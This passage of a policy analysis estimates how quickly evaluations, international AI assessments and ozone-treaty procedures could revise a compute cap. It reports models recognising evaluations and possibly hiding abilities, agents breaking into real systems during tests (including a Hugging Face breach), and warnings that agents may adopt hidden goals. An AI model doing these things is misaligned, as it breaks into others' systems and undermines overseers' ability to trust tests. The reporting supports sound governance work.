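Tests also become outdated. Before April 2025 no model could complete the institute's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, and a year later Mythos Preview solved 73% of them. The institute warned at the time that test networks without defences would soon be too easy to tell the best models apart. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws. But the model scored only 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, according to *GPT-6 Astra*, an analysis by the consultancy noze. If a replacement test takes five months to build, as Zero Energy did, several generations of models may appear before it is ready.

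A worn-out test could still serve as a treaty's warning level, because the parties would only need to know whether a model passes it. But the score may rise too abruptly to give any warning. On Zero Energy, a model released in July scored zero and one released in September scored 100%. If the parties had chosen that range as their warning level, they would have seen no partial success beforehand to suggest that the ability was close. The Last Ones gave more warning because the institute counted completed steps. Opus 4.6, released in February, averaged 16 of the 32 steps, so testers could see partial progress about two months before another model completed them all.

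Outside experts may also disagree about what a model has shown. In September the security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra and found that it could consistently exploit serious weaknesses, but *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concluded that these abilities did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. In December the institute reported that the same model had broken into its hardened network in every completed run. The findings may be compatible, since Zero Energy had no active defenders and the setup error helped the models. Even so, a committee reading Irregular's report would have had good reason to wait, and at 20× growth a year, a three-month wait uses up a third of an order of magnitude.

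The last source of delay is that models increasingly recognise tests. A model can spot a simulated network by its missing users, lack of internet access or unnaturally tidy files. A model that notices these signs may behave more cautiously than it would elsewhere, or may hide an ability that would lead its developers to restrict it. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) recorded more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra could tell when it was being evaluated. A failed test is therefore weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability, and a regulator relies on failed tests when it decides that a cap is still safe. The Zero Energy result isn't open to the same doubt, because a model that succeeds every time hasn't hidden the ability being tested.

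More realistic tests would be harder for models to recognise as tests, but they also carry risks. Martin reported that in the summer of 2026, models from four big developers got into real computer systems during security tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. Testers therefore have good reason to disconnect their networks from the internet, even if this makes the networks look less realistic.

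### What testers would have to measure under a cap

All of this testing follows the strongest models, which is sensible while nothing limits training compute. Under a compute cap, the danger would come from models trained just below the cap, so a regulator would want to know how much more a model can do than one trained with the same compute a year earlier. That comparison would directly measure how much algorithmic progress increases hacking ability, whereas current estimates of algorithmic progress mostly come from general benchmarks.

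To do this, the testers would need the training compute of every model they examined, which the treaty's inspectors could supply. They would also need to give each generation the same token budget and tools, as McFadyen and colleagues recommend, or they might mistake a more generous test for a better model. And they would need to examine many more models, because more developers can afford a run just below the cap than one at today's frontier. At $168 a run, twelve runs on each of 100 models would cost about $200,000 in model usage, which would not be the main expense. The testers would more likely run short of people able to judge the results.

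Testers would have less work to do under a cap set well below the existing frontier, because larger models have already shown which abilities to look for and testers have already built the tests. The Last Ones is too easy for the best models of December 2026, but it could show when models below a cap start to approach the level of Mythos Preview. Testers could skip the five months of test-building for as long as the capped models trailed the old frontier.

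How long an ability takes to reach smaller models is the hardest thing to determine from this record. According to gentic.news, GPT-5.5 became the second model to solve The Last Ones, soon after Mythos Preview, succeeding in 2 of 10 attempts. But GPT-5.5 was a rival frontier model, so the result is weak evidence about developers with far less compute. The median cost of solving Zero Energy fell from $429 to $168 between two models released eleven weeks apart, but that reflects the compute used to run a model, which a training cap doesn't limit.

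Weaker models show some signs of catching up on easier hacking tasks. Booz Allen found that open and closed models from America and China all scored close to the maximum against a deliberately planted flaw. Against a real flaw hidden in a large software library, all nine frontier models it tried scored zero. Neither result shows how far apart the models are, because the first task was too easy and the second too hard. The NCSC attributed the rise in AI-assisted attacks partly to cheap, capable open models, but also to illegal resellers of access to AI services, so some attackers may have been using much larger models.

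The rates of progress in general benchmarks can at least provide a forecast to check. Suppose the level of Mythos Preview first appeared in April 2026. Developers with a tenth or a hundredth of its training compute would then reach it around these dates:

| Training compute | Methods improve 3× a year | 20× a year | 60× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-tenth of Mythos Preview's | May 2028 | January 2027 | End of October 2026 |
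| One-hundredth | June 2030 | October 2027 | May 2027 |

Hacking ability may spread faster or slower than general ability. Long attacks take persistence over many steps, which smaller models might be slower to acquire. But hacking is well suited to automated training because it is easy to check whether an attack has worked. Testers could find out which by running The Last Ones every few months on models of known training compute.

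Suppose a treaty body did this every three months and needed another month to test the models and report. A dangerous ability could then go unreported for up to four months, which would use up 0.43 orders of magnitude of the margin at 20× a year and 0.59 at 60×. If the old tests had become too easy and the body had to spend five months building a new one first, the figures would rise to 0.98 and 1.33. Keeping a harder test in reserve would avoid that delay and save more than half an order of magnitude of the margin. The delay is one of the few parts of the response time that testers could shorten without any government's agreement.

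## How long international scientific assessment of AI takes

Once testers have a result, experts from many countries have to agree on what it means. Two international bodies now do this kind of work for AI. The older one writes the *International AI Safety Report*, and the newer one is a United Nations panel. Neither can limit what developers train, but their publication dates show how far international assessments lag behind the evidence.

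### From Bletchley Park to the second report

In November 2023, governments at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park commissioned a scientific report on the risks of advanced AI. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired it. An interim version by 75 experts came out in May 2024, six and a half months after the summit. The first full *International AI Safety Report* came out on 29 January 2025, almost fifteen months after the summit. It involved 96 experts and was backed by 30 countries.

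The International AI Safety Report covers evidence up to 5 December 2024, eight weeks before its publication. On 20 December OpenAI announced test results for o3, a model that did far better than its predecessors on hard problems in mathematics, programming and reasoning. Bengio added a note warning that AI had gained abilities since the report was written.

Planning for the second report ran from February to July 2025, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published it in early February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed. Specialists commented on early drafts, and then a combined draft went to senior researchers, companies, civil society groups and an advisory panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. The writers decided which comments to accept, and no government had to approve the text. The writers also narrowed the subject to risks at the frontier of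 AI, leaving out topics such as privacy, copyright and environmental damage.

### The shorter updates

The writers had already concluded that one report a year was too slow. In Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, they recalled that reasoning models were new and their implications uncertain when the first report appeared. By October 2025, millions of people used them every day. According to an abstract on the website of Mila, the Quebec institute that provides part of the report's secretariat, significant changes happen within months and sometimes weeks.

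They therefore introduced Key Updates, short reports on selected developments. The first, published on 15 October 2025, covered new capabilities and their implications for several serious risks. On 25 November, PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025) announced another, on risk management and technical safeguards.

The updates covered fewer topics than the full report, so a development outside those topics had to wait for the next full report. They lost less agreement among governments than one might expect, because governments had never negotiated the wording of the full report either. The advisory panel stayed involved. *First key update* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, lists a national representative on the panel and four outside groups that contributed.

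The first update came eight and a half months after the first report, the second six weeks later, and the next full report ten weeks after that. Spacing these three publications evenly would have been more helpful, because the longest wait would have been about four months.

### How the wording on biological weapons changed

In May 2024 the interim report found no clear evidence that AI helped would-be attackers obtain dangerous pathogens more easily than the internet already did. The full report, published in January 2025, found that new models could write step-by-step instructions for making pathogens and toxins that were better than plans written by experts with doctorates, though it remained uncertain how useful a novice would find them. OpenAI had raised its rating of this risk from low to medium when it released o1-preview in September 2024, so the full report came about four and a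 half months after the company's tests.

The wording changed again after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. Anthropic released the model with stronger safeguards because it could not rule out, from its tests, that the model would help novices build such weapons. OpenAI took a similar step that summer. The first Key Update covered these decisions in October, just under five months after Anthropic's release. In February 2026, eight and a half months after the release, Bengio and colleagues listed them among the main developments of the past year.

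Even the strongest of these statements describes what companies failed to rule out, and doesn't establish that any model would have enabled an attack. If a treaty had required proof of danger before the parties lowered the cap, they could have gone through all of these editions without lowering it. They might have lowered it in 2025 if the treaty had instead required evidence of safety.

### The UN panel

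The United Nations took longer to begin. In September 2024, world leaders agreed in the Global Digital Compact to create a scientific panel on AI. Negotiations on its design started in January 2025, and by mid-May member states were on their fifth reading of the draft, according to the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue*. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), adopted without a vote on 26 August, established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI.

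The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records that on 12 February 2026 the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint 40 experts for three years, with the United States and Paraguay against. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that Russia, China and America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour. The American delegate objected to how the UN had selected the members, and Inquirer Plus quoted her refusal to "cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes might influence.

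The panel has no such authority. The General Assembly told it to summarise existing research in one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year. It can also issue briefs on specific themes when it sees a need, but its mandate excludes military AI. It could report that models trained below a cap had passed a warning level, but it couldn't recommend a lower cap. The mandate also gives it no means of testing models, so it would need someone else's results. Its annual report goes to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of governments and others that lasts at most two days a year.

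The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) worked quickly once it was set up. It first met in March 2026 and released a preliminary report on 1 July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. The latest dated source in the report's reference list is from 1 June, so its newest evidence was at most about a month old at publication. The members affirmed a broad consensus, without each having to agree with every point. The panel plans to release its first comprehensive report in 2027.

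The preliminary report described the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview twelve weeks after Anthropic announced the model. Its evidence included a 27-year-old flaw that a model had found in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The panel also noted that the best score on CyberGym, a test in which models reproduce known software flaws, had risen from 22.6% to 83.1% in a year. By the time the report came out, the AI Security Institute had published two evaluations of Mythos Preview.

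The panel was more hesitant about biological weapons. It wrote that AI was steadily lowering the expertise needed to make biological agents, but said it could not yet draw confident conclusions about the extent of the risk. This was more than thirteen months after Anthropic added safeguards because of the same risk. The two positions are compatible, since a company can take precautions against a danger that scientists don't yet understand well. But a government that wanted to keep a cap high could cite the panel in support.

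The preliminary report came 21 months after the Global Digital Compact, and the panel itself worked for about four of those months. If methods improve 20× a year, a 21-month delay uses up 2.3 orders of magnitude of the buffer. The founders of a cap treaty would therefore be wise to appoint its scientists before it enters into force.

### A warning two months after the event

The panel used its power to issue briefs within three months of its first report. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The panel published its assessment of the break-in on 21 September, about two months later, in time for the annual gathering of world leaders in New York. It released the text as an "advance unedited version", and the UN had no right to review or approve the findings.

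The panel announced the brief in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), where it said that stopping this one incident gave no assurance that people could keep control of more capable agents. A misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had occurred together in a real system. The panel warned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and hide what they are doing, but it did not predict a severe loss of control. Xinhua, China's state news agency, carried the warning the same day in *Traditional safeguards for AI agents are unraveling* (2026).

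Two weeks later, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, objected to the panel's choice of incident and the secrecy of its workings. They argued that the panel had treated a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery, when existing rules on company liability could have dealt with it. Much of this dispute is about emphasis, since the panel had named neglected cybersecurity as the immediate lesson. Still, a company or government that disliked a warning could use the same objections to ask for a second opinion.

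The panel's design leaves it open to such complaints. Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, points out in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that briefs get less scientific scrutiny than annual reports. Governments could not agree on how the panel should work, so the founding resolution doesn't say who sets its rules of procedure. Four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. When the General Assembly appointed the members, Britain's delegate urged them to agree on and publish a procedure for using evidence and handling disagreements.

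The panel also has much other work to do. By 20 November it had issued another brief, which the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* describes as examining what countries need to benefit from AI. China had asked for that subject to be a core issue. A panel with such a broad remit could easily miss the first models to pass a warning level unless someone had the specific job of watching for them.

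### The climate panel's seven-year cycle

Governments play a much larger part in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). They help define the questions, comment on drafts and approve the summaries, while scientists write the reports and remain responsible for the evidence. A full cycle takes six to seven years, according to Oweke.

The sixth assessment took slightly longer, almost seven and a half years. It began in October 2015, when governments elected new leaders for the panel, and the governments agreed on the outlines of the main volumes in September 2017. The volume on physical science came out in August 2021, those on impacts and on cutting emissions in February and April 2022, and the final synthesis in March 2023. If AI methods improved 20× a year, they would improve by nearly ten orders of magnitude over a cycle of that length, and no usable cap could have that large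 a margin.

Line-by-line approval took up very little of the assessment's time. At the end of each volume, government delegates go through the summary for policymakers sentence by sentence until none of them objects to the wording. The authors attend and can refuse changes that contradict the underlying chapters. Approval of the physical science volume took two weeks, from 26 July to 6 August 2021. The authors had stopped accepting new studies on 31 January, about six months before publication. Planning, choosing authors, and several rounds of drafting and review took up most of the remaining years.

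A treaty body could therefore adopt the IPCC's approval session without adopting its full assessment cycle. Delegates could probably approve a two-page finding on a single test in a few days if they all wanted to finish. Oweke notes that IPCC approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised. A state whose developers were training just below the cap would have an obvious motive to keep arguing, and at 20× growth a year, each month of argument would use up 0.11 orders of magnitude of the buffer.

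### Agreement or speed

The best reason for a slow assessment is that a government can't easily disown a sentence it has approved. A cap treaty would need that kind of commitment, because lowering the cap would cost some states more than others, and those states would look for weaknesses in the evidence. The delays in AI assessment so far show what slowness would cost:

| Publication and subject | Delay | Orders of magnitude lost at 3× a year | At 20× | At 60× |
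|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN brief on the Hugging Face breach | 2 months | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| UN preliminary report on Mythos Preview | 12 weeks | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| First Key Update on safeguards against biological misuse | Just under 5 months | 0.19 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| Second full report on the same safeguards | 8.5 months | 0.34 | 0.92 | 1.25 |
| Any annual report, if a finding just misses an eight-week cut-off | 14 months | 0.56 | 1.52 | 2.07 |

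More time would not necessarily have brought more agreement. The United States is not on the list of countries that nominated advisers for the second *International AI Safety Report*, although China is, and the United States voted against the UN panel. It objected mainly to the UN having any authority over AI, and another year of peer review would not have resolved that objection. A finding that the US government rejects would be of little use to a cap treaty, because the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers, according to the UN panel, while China has 15%.

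A standing body that can issue a warning alone avoids these delays, but it will sometimes be wrong, and each false alarm will make the next warning easier to ignore. States could reduce this problem by doing the slow part first, which is negotiating which tests count and what score is the warning level. Scientists would then only have to certify that a model had reached that level. *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a review of treaty proposals by Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), describes a suggestion by the researcher Luca Righetti for tests whose results would persuade policymakers beyond doubt that a pause was justified, such as a randomised trial of whether AI enables people without expertise to make a biological weapon. The ozone treaty's assessment panels, which report to the parties of a single treaty, are a closer model for this arrangement than the UN's AI panel.

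Tests agreed in advance go out of date, and a new danger may not fit any of them. The body would still need the right to warn about unexpected dangers, and those warnings would be open to the same objections as the UN brief.

The burden of proof also matters. Righetti assumes that policymakers will have to show that a model is dangerous. Scholefield and colleagues contrast this with Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who would make developers provide evidence that it is safe. Miotti and Wasil's approach could mean lowering a compute cap on a fixed schedule unless the scientists agreed that it could stay where it was. A slow or deadlocked assessment would then lead to a lower cap instead of leaving the old one in force. Delay would hurt developers, and states with large AI industries would be less willing to join.

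If the parties keep the usual burden of proof, the choice of assessor greatly affects the margin. Suppose an ability can go unreported for four months under quarterly testing. If a standing body then takes two months to confirm the result, the detection lag is at worst six months, or 0.65 orders of magnitude at growth of 20× a year. With an annual report and an eight-week cut-off, the lag is eighteen months, or 1.95 orders of magnitude, before governments begin to discuss a new cap.

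## The ozone treaty's fast adjustments and slow amendments

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is a rare treaty whose members have repeatedly lowered a numerical limit as the science changed. It restricts chemicals that destroy ozone, the gas high in the atmosphere that blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet light. It first covered chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, and halons, used to put out fires. Each country's limit for these was a percentage of what it had produced and consumed in 1986, so governments could tighten it by changing a number. The parties can change the protocol by adjustment, which takes about eight months from decision to legal force, or by amendment, which usually takes more than two years.

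### The two routes

An adjustment changes the limits on chemicals that the protocol already covers. The original rules are in *Article 2*, published by the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty. The secretariat must circulate a proposed adjustment at least six months before the meeting that will decide on it. If the parties try and fail to reach consensus at the meeting, a two-thirds majority of those voting can adopt the change, provided that majority represents at least half of the parties' total consumption of the chemicals. The decision becomes binding on every party, including any that voted against it, six months after the UN notifies them, unless the decision sets another date.

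The parties later dropped the consumption test. Under the current version of the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 2*, the two-thirds must include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other countries voting. The parties have always reached consensus on adjustments.

An amendment changes the treaty in other ways, such as by adding a chemical. It follows Article 9 of the protocol's parent treaty, reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (1985). An amendment needs the same six months' notice and two-thirds vote as an adjustment, but each government must then ratify it, often through a national parliament. Unless the amendment sets its own threshold, it enters into force 90 days after two-thirds of the protocol's parties have ratified it, and it binds only those that have. A state that does nothing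 is bound by an adjustment but not by an amendment. An adjustment is also stricter than a no-objection procedure, since an objection after the vote has no effect.

The 1987 text also scheduled two cuts. CFC limits would fall to 80% of the 1986 level in July 1993 and to 50% in July 1998. The second cut would take effect unless two-thirds of the parties voting, representing two-thirds of consumption, decided against it, so a deadlocked meeting would have left it in place. A compute treaty could schedule yearly cuts in the same way, so that opponents of a lower cap would need a supermajority to block it.

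### From the ozone hole to a lower limit

Mario Molina and Sherry Rowland warned in 1974 that CFCs could deplete the ozone layer over several decades. In 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported a hole that opened in the ozone layer above Antarctica every spring (United Nations, 2018). Governments adopted the Vienna Convention that year, but it set no binding limits. They agreed to binding limits in the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, and it entered into force in January 1989.

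By then scientists already suspected that the limits were too weak. Four expert panels had started work in October 1988 and had draft conclusions by July 1989. In its *Note by the Executive Director* (1989), the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) told governments that CFCs were a major cause of the Antarctic ozone hole and that ozone losses would probably continue even if every country obeyed the 1987 limits. UNEP's director urged the parties to eliminate 95% of production and consumption by 2000 and the rest by 2005.

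In London on 29 June 1990, the parties went further and agreed to cut CFCs by 50% from 1995, by 85% from 1997 and completely from 2000, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex I* (1990). They also agreed to review the schedule in 1992 with the aim of speeding it up. The adjustment entered into force on 7 March 1991 (Marine Mammal Commission, *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer*, 1990), almost six years after the discovery of the ozone hole and 29 months after the panels began work. If AI methods improved 20× a year, 29 months would use up 3.1 orders of magnitude of a compute cap's margin.

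Only eight of the 29 months came after the vote. Much of the rest went to preparing the proposal. UNEP had to send it out by the end of December 1989. It wanted delegates to finish the text in early September, more than nine months before the vote, to leave time for translation.

Manufacturers also had time to comply after the cuts became legally binding. The first deep cut in the London schedule was set for 1995, which gave them more than four years to change their products and equipment. In 1992 the parties moved the CFC phase-out date for industrial countries from 2000 to 1996, while developing countries had longer. AI developers would need less time to comply, because they can stop a training run without building a new factory.

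### Two changes from the same meeting

The London meeting also adopted an amendment that brought more chemicals under control, including carbon tetrachloride and the solvent methyl chloroform. The parties had the same evidence for the amendment as for the adjustment, so comparing the two is a good test of the procedures. The amendment took effect seventeen months after the adjustment did, on 10 August 1992 according to the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993). Even then it bound only the states that had ratified it, and only 65 had done so by July 1993, according to a United Nations handbook.

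Later changes took about as long. The table shows the time from adoption to entry into force for three adjustments and four of the protocol's five amendments, and how many orders of magnitude a compute cap would lose to the same delay. The date for the 1992 amendment comes from the United Nations Treaty Collection, and the date for the 1999 one from the University of Oregon's *Amendment To The Montreal Protocol On Substances That Deplete The Ozone Layer* (1999).

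| Change | Adopted | In force | Months | Lost at 3× a year | At 20× | At 60× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| London adjustment | June 1990 | March 1991 | 8 | 0.33 | 0.89 | 1.22 |
| Vienna adjustment | December 1995 | August 1996 | 8 | 0.32 | 0.86 | 1.18 |
| Quito adjustment | November 2018 | June 2019 | 7 | 0.29 | 0.80 | 1.09 |
| Copenhagen Amendment | November 1992 | June 1994 | 19 | 0.74 | 2.02 | 2.76 |
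| London Amendment | June 1990 | August 1992 | 25 | 1.01 | 2.75 | 3.76 |
| Kigali Amendment | October 2016 | January 2019 | 27 | 1.06 | 2.88 | 3.93 |
| Beijing Amendment | December 1999 | February 2002 | 27 | 1.06 | 2.90 | 3.97 |

The adjustments took more than six months to take effect because the six-month wait begins only when the UN sends its formal notice. The United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996) went out two months after the vote in Vienna, and the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (2018) went out six weeks after the Quito decision. An adjustment therefore takes at least fourteen months from proposal to legal force: six months' notice before the meeting, about two months of paperwork and six months of waiting afterwards. At 20× a year, that allows 1.5 orders of magnitude of growth.

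Most of that time depends on rules that a treaty's drafters can choose. A compute treaty with one month's notice, two weeks for paperwork and a one-month wait would need two and a half months, or 0.27 orders of magnitude. The parties to the ozone treaty can already shorten the final wait by setting an earlier date in their decision.

The text of an adjustment can be very short. One adjustment in 1995 changed the limit on hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which replaced CFCs in many products and do less damage to ozone. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*, the parties replaced the words "Three point one" with "Two point eight" in the formula for the limit. The text lowering a cap on FLOP could be just as short.

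The parties made a much larger change to HCFCs in September 2007. They moved the main phase-out forward by ten years, to 2020 in industrial countries and 2030 in developing ones, with small allowances for servicing old equipment. Developing countries also had to freeze their use in 2013 instead of 2016. Because HCFCs were already under control, the parties could make these changes as an adjustment, which took effect the following year for every party already bound by the HCFC controls.

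However, the parties have not used the fast route often. The Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists rounds in 1990, 1992, 1995, 1997, 1999, 2007 and 2018. The shortest gap was two years. If a compute cap lost a factor of 20 a year, it would lose 2.6 orders of magnitude in that time. An AI treaty that needed a new cap every year would have to be revised more often than the ozone parties have ever adjusted theirs.

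### The Kigali Amendment

The next replacements were hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which don't destroy ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. The protocol did not yet cover HFCs, so adding them required an amendment. Micronesia and Mauritius proposed one in 2009, and the United States, Canada and Mexico followed with their own proposal. ECOLEX's *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2016) describes seven years of negotiations before the parties reached a compromise. They adopted the amendment in Kigali, Rwanda, on 15 October 2016. It commits countries to cutting HFCs by more than 80% over 30 years.

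The amendment set its own, lower threshold. According to the *Kigali Amendment Factsheet*, it would enter into force on 1 January 2019 if 20 parties had ratified by then. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Story* records the twentieth ratification on 17 November 2017, thirteen months before the start date. The default rule required ratification by two-thirds of the parties, which was reached only in late May 2022, according to the ratification dates in the Ozone Secretariat's *Status of ratification, acceptance or approval of the Kigali Amendment* (2025). Under that rule, the amendment would have entered into force in August 2022.

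A low threshold gets an amendment into force early, but it doesn't bind the states that matter most:

| Party | Ratified or accepted | Time since adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Germany and the United Kingdom | 14 November 2017 | 1 year 1 month |
| European Union | 27 September 2018 | 1 year 11 months |
| Japan | 18 December 2018 | 2 years 2 months |
| Russia | 3 October 2020 | Almost 4 years |
| China | 17 June 2021 | 4 years 8 months |
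| India | 27 September 2021 | 4 years 11 months |
| Brazil | 19 October 2022 | 6 years |
| United States | 31 October 2022 | 6 years |
| Saudi Arabia | 10 September 2025 | 8 years 11 months |

The United States and China have most of the computing power in the world's top AI supercomputers. If a lower compute cap had followed the Kigali dates, more than four and a half years would have passed before it bound either country. If methods improved 20× a year, they would have improved by six orders of magnitude before China joined and by almost eight before the United States did.

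The practical delay was somewhat shorter than the ratification dates suggest, because the US Congress ordered cuts in HFCs in December 2020, almost two years before the US ratified. But hesitation by one large state can spread. After China ratified, Dialogue Earth argued that the first Trump administration's failure to act had taken pressure off China and others.

The Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. The fall came fifteen years after the first proposals to control HFCs under the treaty. Adding chemicals to the treaty remains difficult. Refindustry's *ABRAVA tracks Montreal Protocol talks affecting Brazil’s HVACR sector* (2026) reports that a proposal to control nitrous oxide stalled at talks in July 2026 for lack of consensus.

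The founders of a compute treaty would therefore need to define its scope broadly at the start. If the cap covered only pre-training, for example, and developers moved most of their computation into post-training, the parties could lower the cap quickly and still miss the danger. They would need an amendment to extend the cap to post-training.

### Panels that report to one treaty

The protocol requires the parties to reassess the limits at least every four years from 1990. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 6*, they must convene expert panels at least a year before each assessment, and the panels must report within a year of being convened. Three panels now cover atmospheric science, environmental effects, and technology and economics.

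The Ozone Secretariat's *Annex VI* required each panel to deliver its first report, with a summary of about ten pages for policymakers, ten months before the London meeting where the parties would vote. A working group of governments then had to combine the reports and draft recommendations, and the secretariat had to send out the combined version at least eight months before the meeting. With another eight months from the vote to legal force, the process took a year and a half from the panels' reports. At a growth rate of 20× a year, that delay would use up 1.95 orders of magnitude of a compute cap's buffer.

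Four years between assessments proved too long while the science was moving fast. In 1989, UNEP's director had pointed out that requiring assessments "at least" every four years allowed the panels to meet every two. The next reports came out in November and December 1991, and the parties tightened the limits again a year later. At the same 1992 meeting, they asked the technology panel to report every year on progress in replacing the chemicals (Ozone Secretariat, *Decision IV/13*). The main scientific assessments have kept to the four-year cycle. The tenth came out in 2022 and the next is due at the end of 2026, according to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026).

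If algorithmic progress runs at 20× a year, a four-year cycle would use up 5.2 orders of magnitude of a compute cap's buffer, so no AI treaty could copy that schedule. The link between the ozone panels and the treaty's decisions is a more useful model. The ozone panels report to a meeting of parties that can change a specific limit, while the UN's AI panel reports to a general discussion among governments. The ozone parties also get advice on the danger, how far they can cut, and at what cost. An AI treaty could ask a technology panel for a yearly estimate of algorithmic progress and leave broader questions about risk to a less frequent scientific report.

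### The return of CFC-11

The panels and the parties can act only on what scientists detect. Manufacturers once used CFC-11 to make insulating foam, and production for such uses should have ended worldwide by 2010. The amount in the atmosphere fell as expected until about 2012, when the decline slowed. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues reported in *Nature* that emissions had risen by about a quarter since 2012, probably because someone was secretly producing CFC-11.

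A year later, another team used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace roughly half or more of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities had begun inspecting foam factories and prosecuting offenders. Global emissions fell sharply between 2018 and 2019, back to about their level before the rise, and scientists published the evidence in early 2021. Detecting the rise had taken more than five years, the fall took about one, and it took almost two more to publish evidence of the fall.

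The delay was partly technical. Old foam and equipment still leak CFC-11, and winds vary from year to year, so the team had to rule out innocent explanations. A similar problem has arisen with HFCs. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025) lists the mismatch between measured and reported HFC emissions among the meeting's more contentious topics.

Five years would be far too slow for compute, because a forbidden training run takes months and would be finished before inspectors arrived. But if large clusters of chips were in monitored data centres, as Barnett proposes, inspectors could notice an oversized run while it was still going on, without having to infer a violation from the global atmosphere. A hidden cluster would be harder to find, and outside scientists could not detect it from air samples.

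### Why a compute cap would be harder to lower

Each further cut became easier for the ozone parties to accept as substitutes got better and cheaper. By 1989 the technical panel saw no technical obstacle to phasing out CFCs and halons, and substitutes existed for almost all uses of methyl chloroform. The economic panel thought costs would not prevent even the strictest option if poorer countries got help with new technology. DuPont, the largest CFC maker, had already promised to stop production and expected to sell the replacements.

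Better technology would have the opposite effect on a compute cap. A new refrigerant cools food without destroying ozone, but a better training method lets developers reach dangerous capabilities as well as useful ones with less compute.

If a cut only offset a year's improvement in methods, developers could still build the same systems as the year before, so the cut need not leave anyone worse off. But each year the parties would see a wider gap between the systems their chips could train and the systems the treaty allowed, and they would be more tempted to keep the old cap. Each cut would also extend inspections further, eventually to universities and ordinary companies.

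Money would solve less of this problem for a compute cap than for the ozone treaty. The ozone parties set up a fund to help developing countries comply, and their technology panel estimates that it will need $1.28–1.75 billion for 2027–2029. Under a compute cap, the United States and China would lose the most, and a fund of that size could hardly compensate them.

The cuts to a compute cap would also have to be much larger. The London schedule cut CFCs from 100% of the 1986 level to 50% in 1995 and 15% in 1997, reductions of 0.3 and 0.5 orders of magnitude, before ending them. At 20× a year, a compute cap would need a cut of 1.3 orders of magnitude every year. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, calls this difference in speed crucial because ozone loss was slow and roughly linear, while AI development is fast and exponential. He concludes that an AI agreement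 should start with binding restrictions, which the Vienna Convention left for later.

Mistakes were also easier to recover from under the ozone treaty. UNEP estimated in 1989 that each year's delay in cutting the chemicals might add a decade to the ozone layer's recovery, but that recovery remained possible. If a compute cap stayed above the danger level for a few months, one developer could train a dangerous system, and lowering the cap later would not remove the copies.

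The voting rule would be contentious for the same reasons. If a compute treaty copied the 1987 test but counted computing power instead of consumption, the United States could block any cut alone with its 75% share. Under today's double majority, other states could outvote it and bind it to a lower cap, and it might then leave. The ozone treaty lets a party withdraw once it has been bound for four years. Finke notes that no party ever has, but the treaty has never required one to give up a technology as valuable to it as AI.

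## Treaty changes that take effect unless states object

Parties to the ozone treaty can impose an adjustment on a state that voted against it. Governments that would refuse such a rule for AI might accept a no-objection procedure, under which a change binds all parties unless enough of them object by a deadline. The change doesn't have to wait for parliaments to ratify it. The chemical weapons treaty and the main shipping treaties both use this procedure. A single state can block its use for a change to the chemical weapons treaty, while stopping a shipping rule takes objections from a third of the parties, or from parties with half of the world's merchant fleet by tonnage.

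### The deadlines for chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and has 193 members. It bans all chemical weapons, and an annex lists particular chemicals that states must declare and open to inspection. The strictest rules apply to Schedule 1, a list of chemicals with few or no uses except as weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) runs the inspections.

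Any one state can stop an amendment to the main text. A majority of all the parties has to vote in favour with none against, and every state that voted in favour then has to ratify. For changes to the lists, the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article XV* provides a faster route:

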